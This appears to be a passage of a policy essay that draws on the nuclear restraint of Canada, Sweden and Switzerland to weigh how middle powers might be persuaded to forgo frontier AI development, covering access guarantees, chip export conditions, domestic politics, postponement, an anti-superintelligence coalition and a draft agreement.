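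Training an existing model further falls somewhere between using a model and developing one. Sweden's project apparently starts from existing models and adapts them to Swedish. That is far from the frontier, but a country that kept improving a strong open-weight model could get closer without announcing a frontier programme. Civilian reactors gave Sweden a similar opportunity to move towards a bomb in the 1950s.

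A country that forgoes frontier AI in this way also relies on other countries to keep building it. Open-weight models stay a few months behind the frontier only while some developers keep advancing it and others keep publishing their models. If every capable country stopped, open-weight models would stop improving too. Sweden's restraint didn't depend on other countries building the bomb, because its power stations would have run just as well if nobody had it.

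## What the three cases suggest about asking capable states to forgo frontier AI

The histories of Canada, Sweden and Switzerland can suggest what to offer a government in return for forgoing frontier AI, but they do not show that any government would agree. The right offer depends on which explanation of the three countries' nuclear restraint is true. The most likely recipients of such an offer are what writers on AI call middle powers, countries with advanced economies but no frontier developer. All three countries fit this definition.

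### Assurance about other countries' AI

If the three countries went without a bomb mainly because they had no pressing need for one, a middle power is more likely to forgo frontier AI when it feels safe from other countries' AI. In the 1960s, India sought assurance that it would be safe from other countries' nuclear weapons, found none it trusted, and eventually built a bomb.

Middle powers have recent reasons for doubt. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) recounts that an American order suspended Anthropic's best models in June 2026, less than two weeks after the company had extended access to one of them, Mythos, to fifteen partner countries. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the order, which Washington later lifted, covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

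Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes one way to get a firmer guarantee. A middle power can align with the United States or China, committing fully to that country's AI ecosystem in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of technological independence for advanced American models and a huge data centre project. Chatham House advises countries that align to write down each side's obligations and the grounds for suspending access, and to keep enough experts to evaluate foreign systems in case they need to leave. It admits that alignment is a bet on one superpower, and offers it as one option alongside specialising in part of the supply chain, pooling resources with other countries and mixing suppliers.

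Such a guarantee would be weaker than the protection Canada had in the Cold War, which came from its location rather than from a promise. The United States could switch off a model in Toronto with fairly little harm to itself.

An essay from the research group Forethought proposes ways for middle powers to deter a cut-off from frontier AI. It assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and that the United States needs its allies to stay ahead of China. It therefore recommends that middle powers host data centres, invest in the leading AI companies and use their models so widely that the companies would lose heavily by cutting them off. They should also be willing to turn to China if Washington refuses them access. If all this fails, the essay proposes that they demand that superintelligence be built to refuse any order to crush them. It acknowledges that the United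 States would then have to give up the power to retrain the system or switch it off, and that outsiders would find this very hard to verify. No nuclear power ever offered Sweden a comparable guarantee that its weapons could not be used against Sweden.

The essay advises middle powers against developing frontier AI because they could hardly catch up. They would be giving up something they probably could not have, which makes American assurances easier to accept but also gives the United States less reason to offer them. In Sweden, belief in American nuclear protection seems to have eased the decision to forgo nuclear weapons more than it caused it, so assurances may do little to dissuade a government that badly wants its own AI system.

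### Selling access or refusing it

If control of supplies mattered in these cases, the supplies to control for AI are advanced chips and cloud access to models. American policy towards Sweden suggests that selling with conditions works better than refusing to sell. The export freeze of 1948 made self-sufficiency look necessary, but later the availability of cheap enriched uranium made it look like a waste of money.

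The June 2026 order was closer to the freeze. RUSI expects it to strengthen the push for national AI. Around the same time, the European Commission announced a package on technological sovereignty, and a group of British companies announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The order probably did not cause these plans, which would have taken more than a few weeks to prepare, but it gave their supporters a strong argument.

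The United States could also stop a rival project by withholding chips. In *The Moonshot*, an essay written just after the June order, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment estimates that a group of middle powers would need about 3 million advanced chips to reach the frontier. He thinks Washington could easily block the sale because the chips come from one American company, Nvidia. A milder policy would be to sell the chips on condition that buyers not use them to train models above a certain size. That would resemble the fuel agreements of the 1950s, which Sweden signed willingly.

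A supplier can still ask for too much. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that said countries could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It is not publicly known whether the department sent it. A middle power that wants to keep several suppliers would probably resist an exclusive AI agreement, much as neutral Sweden would have found it hard to accept joint control of American missiles.

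### Arguments that work at home

If domestic politics decided these cases, the people to persuade about frontier AI are party leaders and the voters they depend on. In Sweden, Östen Undén persuaded Prime Minister Erlander with an argument about the country's own safety.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht similarly thinks that campaigners today lose influence when they ask a country to spend its scarce bargaining power on a global mission that brings it only indirect benefits. The Swedish record supports his view of which arguments persuade a government. But it also suggests that global and national aims need not conflict, since Undén's work for disarmament abroad seems to have helped turn Swedish voters against a Swedish bomb.

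Public unease about AI could lead a country to build frontier AI or to forgo it. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) cites polling that suggests British voters are beginning to care about technological independence, and that more of them want to limit foreign ownership of infrastructure. A politician could use that mood to argue for a national frontier model as easily as for restraint, much as Swiss ministers cited neutrality both for and against a bomb. Leicht, however, expects voters' fear of AI to endanger any joint frontier project, and his budget sets aside $80 billion to win over people the project would harm.

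Few middle powers have laws that would make a promise of restraint binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to have their models evaluated. A parliament that ruled out frontier AI would be going much further than any of these jurisdictions has.

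### Postponement with a date

If cost and delay mattered in these cases, a government may find it easier to postpone frontier AI than to renounce it. Swedish politicians who could not agree on whether to build a bomb agreed three times to wait, because waiting did not require either side to admit defeat.

The best-known call for restraint in AI is already a call for postponement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely" and strong public support for developing it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead countries to such a moratorium. Critics doubt this. The American Enterprise Institute pointed out that soon after the call, the head of China's Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than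 $53 billion of investment.

The call sets conditions but no date, much like Sweden's postponement, which became harder to end once it depended on the international situation. With a date, a government at least has to reconsider the question.

But waiting costs far more in AI than it did for the bomb. Leicht estimates that a joint frontier project would cost about 500 billion dollars over four years and, according to Reed, expects this to rise by roughly 100 billion for every six months of delay. On those figures, a two-year postponement would raise the cost to about 900 billion. Supporters of a Swedish bomb lost little by waiting, but supporters of a national or European frontier model might reasonably suspect that postponing it meant giving it up. They would need something valuable in return, and a review early enough that the project could still go ahead.

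### A coalition against superintelligence, and its critics

Amadori and co-authors, in a paper from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, want middle powers to go well beyond restraint and form a coalition that stops anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software and refuse AI services from non-members. Penalties for dangerous research would rise gradually to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right to self-defence. The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world output and world population, so that the first to sign would not face the superpowers alone.

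Nothing in the three nuclear cases resembles this. Supply controls worked, to the extent that they did, when leading countries used them on countries that had not yet built a bomb. Miller's research suggests that sanctions deter new programmes much better than they stop existing ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) avoids this difficulty by having the United States and China lead the coalition from the start, so it depends on the cooperation that Amadori and co-authors try to do without.

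Leicht praises the coalition paper's honesty about what constraining the leaders would take, but thinks the plan could not win support. It has "no off-ramps", he writes, and any member could gain a great deal by defecting. More generally, he thinks middle powers can no longer influence how Americans develop AI, because the European Union has repeatedly delayed enforcing its own AI law and no American government would let other countries dictate its policy. He would rather middle powers protected themselves against misuse and made good use of the technology.

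The threshold for starting the coalition solves only part of this problem. It protects the first members from bearing the burden alone, but it does not stop the United States from offering one of them a better deal later. Nuclear suppliers had the same problem on a small scale when Norway offered Sweden heavy water without the inspections that the United States required for its own supplies.

Leicht's most serious warning to a country thinking of abstaining, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, is that countries without frontier AI would still face its dangers, because criminals and foreign competitors would use it against them, but might miss most of the benefits. He compares them to an eighteenth-century society that improved its sailing ships and ignored the Industrial Revolution. Such a country might live comfortably for a long time, but it would have less and less say in world affairs.

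This argument is mostly about countries that shut out foreign AI or fail to secure access to it. Leicht thinks middle powers cannot catch up in a free market, and that trying to become self-sufficient is the most likely way to fall behind. A country that forgoes developing frontier AI but bargains hard for access would be doing much of what he recommends. *The Moonshot* describes the exception, in which the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and Washington cannot be trusted to share them. In that case, a group of countries could become independent only with a frontier model of its own. Leicht doubts that governments will pay for one.

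His critics disagree about what to do instead. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that middle powers first pool the parts of the supply chain they control, such as Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips, and bargain together for access. This would cost far less than $500 billion, and the alliance could still build a model if bargaining failed. guywj admits that the Dutch machines have so far brought almost no influence, because the United States can retaliate in trade and security. Winter-Levy also considers such chokepoints valuable in almost every future.

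The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects deals for access altogether. She was responding to Leicht's later proposal to combine European factories and industrial data with American models. She thinks American companies would end up with most of the profit, and that Europe should build its own technology. Swedish nuclear power is a partial counterexample, since Sweden bought its enriched uranium from the United States but a Swedish company, ASEA, built the country's first commercial power reactor. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company might learn a great deal from a customer's data, whereas uranium did not improve with use.

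### Terms a country like Sweden might accept

Imagine a rich country of ten million people with good computer scientists, a national supercomputer and plenty of electricity. It could not reach the frontier alone, but it could join a European or allied project that might. The United States asks it not to join. The table sets out an agreement that its parliament might accept, with the evidence for each term.

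| | Draft term | Evidence from the nuclear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up | For four years, it trains no model with more than 10²⁶ operations, alone or with others | In 1959 a Swedish party committee found no clear line between protection research and weapon design, so the limit should be a number |
| Accepts | It keeps its largest groups of chips in a few data centres, which inspectors visit twice a year | Sweden's state power company wanted American material in only a few plants, and one or two inspectors came once or twice a year |
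| Keeps | It may train smaller models, use open-weight ones, do safety research and employ a team to test foreign systems | In 1958 protection research kept Swedish experts at work and made postponement acceptable to both sides |
| Receives | It can buy the best American models on the same terms as American customers until two years after the agreement ends, and can also buy elsewhere | Switzerland asked for thirty years of American fuel instead of five to seven, and got it. Sweden also ordered fuel from Britain |
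| Receives | The United States publicly promises to help it against attacks that use AI | The American policy of helping Sweden was secret, and Kennedy rescinded it within eighteen months |
| Reviews | Parliament reviews the agreement after two years and must renew it after four. It can leave earlier if it loses access or a similar country starts a frontier project | Sweden's first postponement lasted two years. Both neutrals tied their restraint to what other countries did |

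The limit of 10²⁶ operations comes from a Californian law, which counts a model as a frontier model if more computing than that went into it. Schwab and colleagues cite estimates that put even the models of Mistral and Cohere, the best-known developers in France and Canada, below the limit. The country would therefore give up nothing it is doing now, but it would lose the chance to join a project of the kind that *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) considers feasible. The *Blueprint* argues that such countries could pool enough computing power, and reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China.

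The United States might not value this promise much. It worried about a Swedish bomb in 1960 because Sweden might have built one, but it would hardly notice a small country's absence from the AI frontier. The country would probably have to offer something else as well. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested that a government able to provide a gigawatt of data centre capacity within one to two years could ask an AI company for equal access in return. Several middle powers could also make the promise jointly, which would be worth more because together they might reach the frontier.

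The country's testing team could also be useful to others. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, suggests that middle powers could evaluate models independently and act as neutral parties in verifying agreements. Many of Sweden's weapons researchers similarly moved into disarmament work after 1968.

The promise of access is the weakest term. An AI company cannot make that promise alone, as the June order showed. The US government would also have to sign, and a later president might still break the agreement. The country could ask for a copy of the model in a data centre on its own soil, but the company would fear theft and would probably insist on controlling the copy itself. Canada accepted a similar arrangement for American warheads. If access stopped, the country could fall back on open-weight models and would be free to join a frontier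 project. By then it would have lost up to four years, which is why the draft also lets the country leave early.

Supporters of a national model might still vote against the agreement. They could accept it if they already doubted that the country would pay for a frontier project, much as Swedish officers found the bomb easier to give up once they preferred to spend the money on other weapons. If a hostile neighbour were gaining a large lead in military AI, the agreement would probably fail, and the nuclear record suggests that better terms would not prevent this.

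### Arsenals and abilities that remained

The restraint of these three countries did not stop the great powers from building up their arsenals. Robichaud notes in Asterisk that the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. Canada built no bomb of its own but helped supply the American and British arsenals.

A country that signed the draft agreement could end up in Canada's position. If it offered data centres in exchange for access, American companies might use them to train the very systems it had promised not to build. It could restrict the companies to running finished models there, but they could then train elsewhere, and the offer would be worth less to them. Canada did not limit its nuclear exports to peaceful uses until it had fairly little to lose by doing so. A country that cares about the overall danger of frontier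 AI, and not only about its own part in it, would need to set such a condition at the start, when it would have the most to lose.

The countries that decided against nuclear weapons also kept the capacity to build them, most clearly Sweden. A country that joined the draft agreement would likewise keep its researchers, its chips and its experience with smaller models. Its ability to catch up would shrink as frontier models advanced, unless better methods greatly reduced the computation needed for training. It might then be able to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without breaking the agreement.
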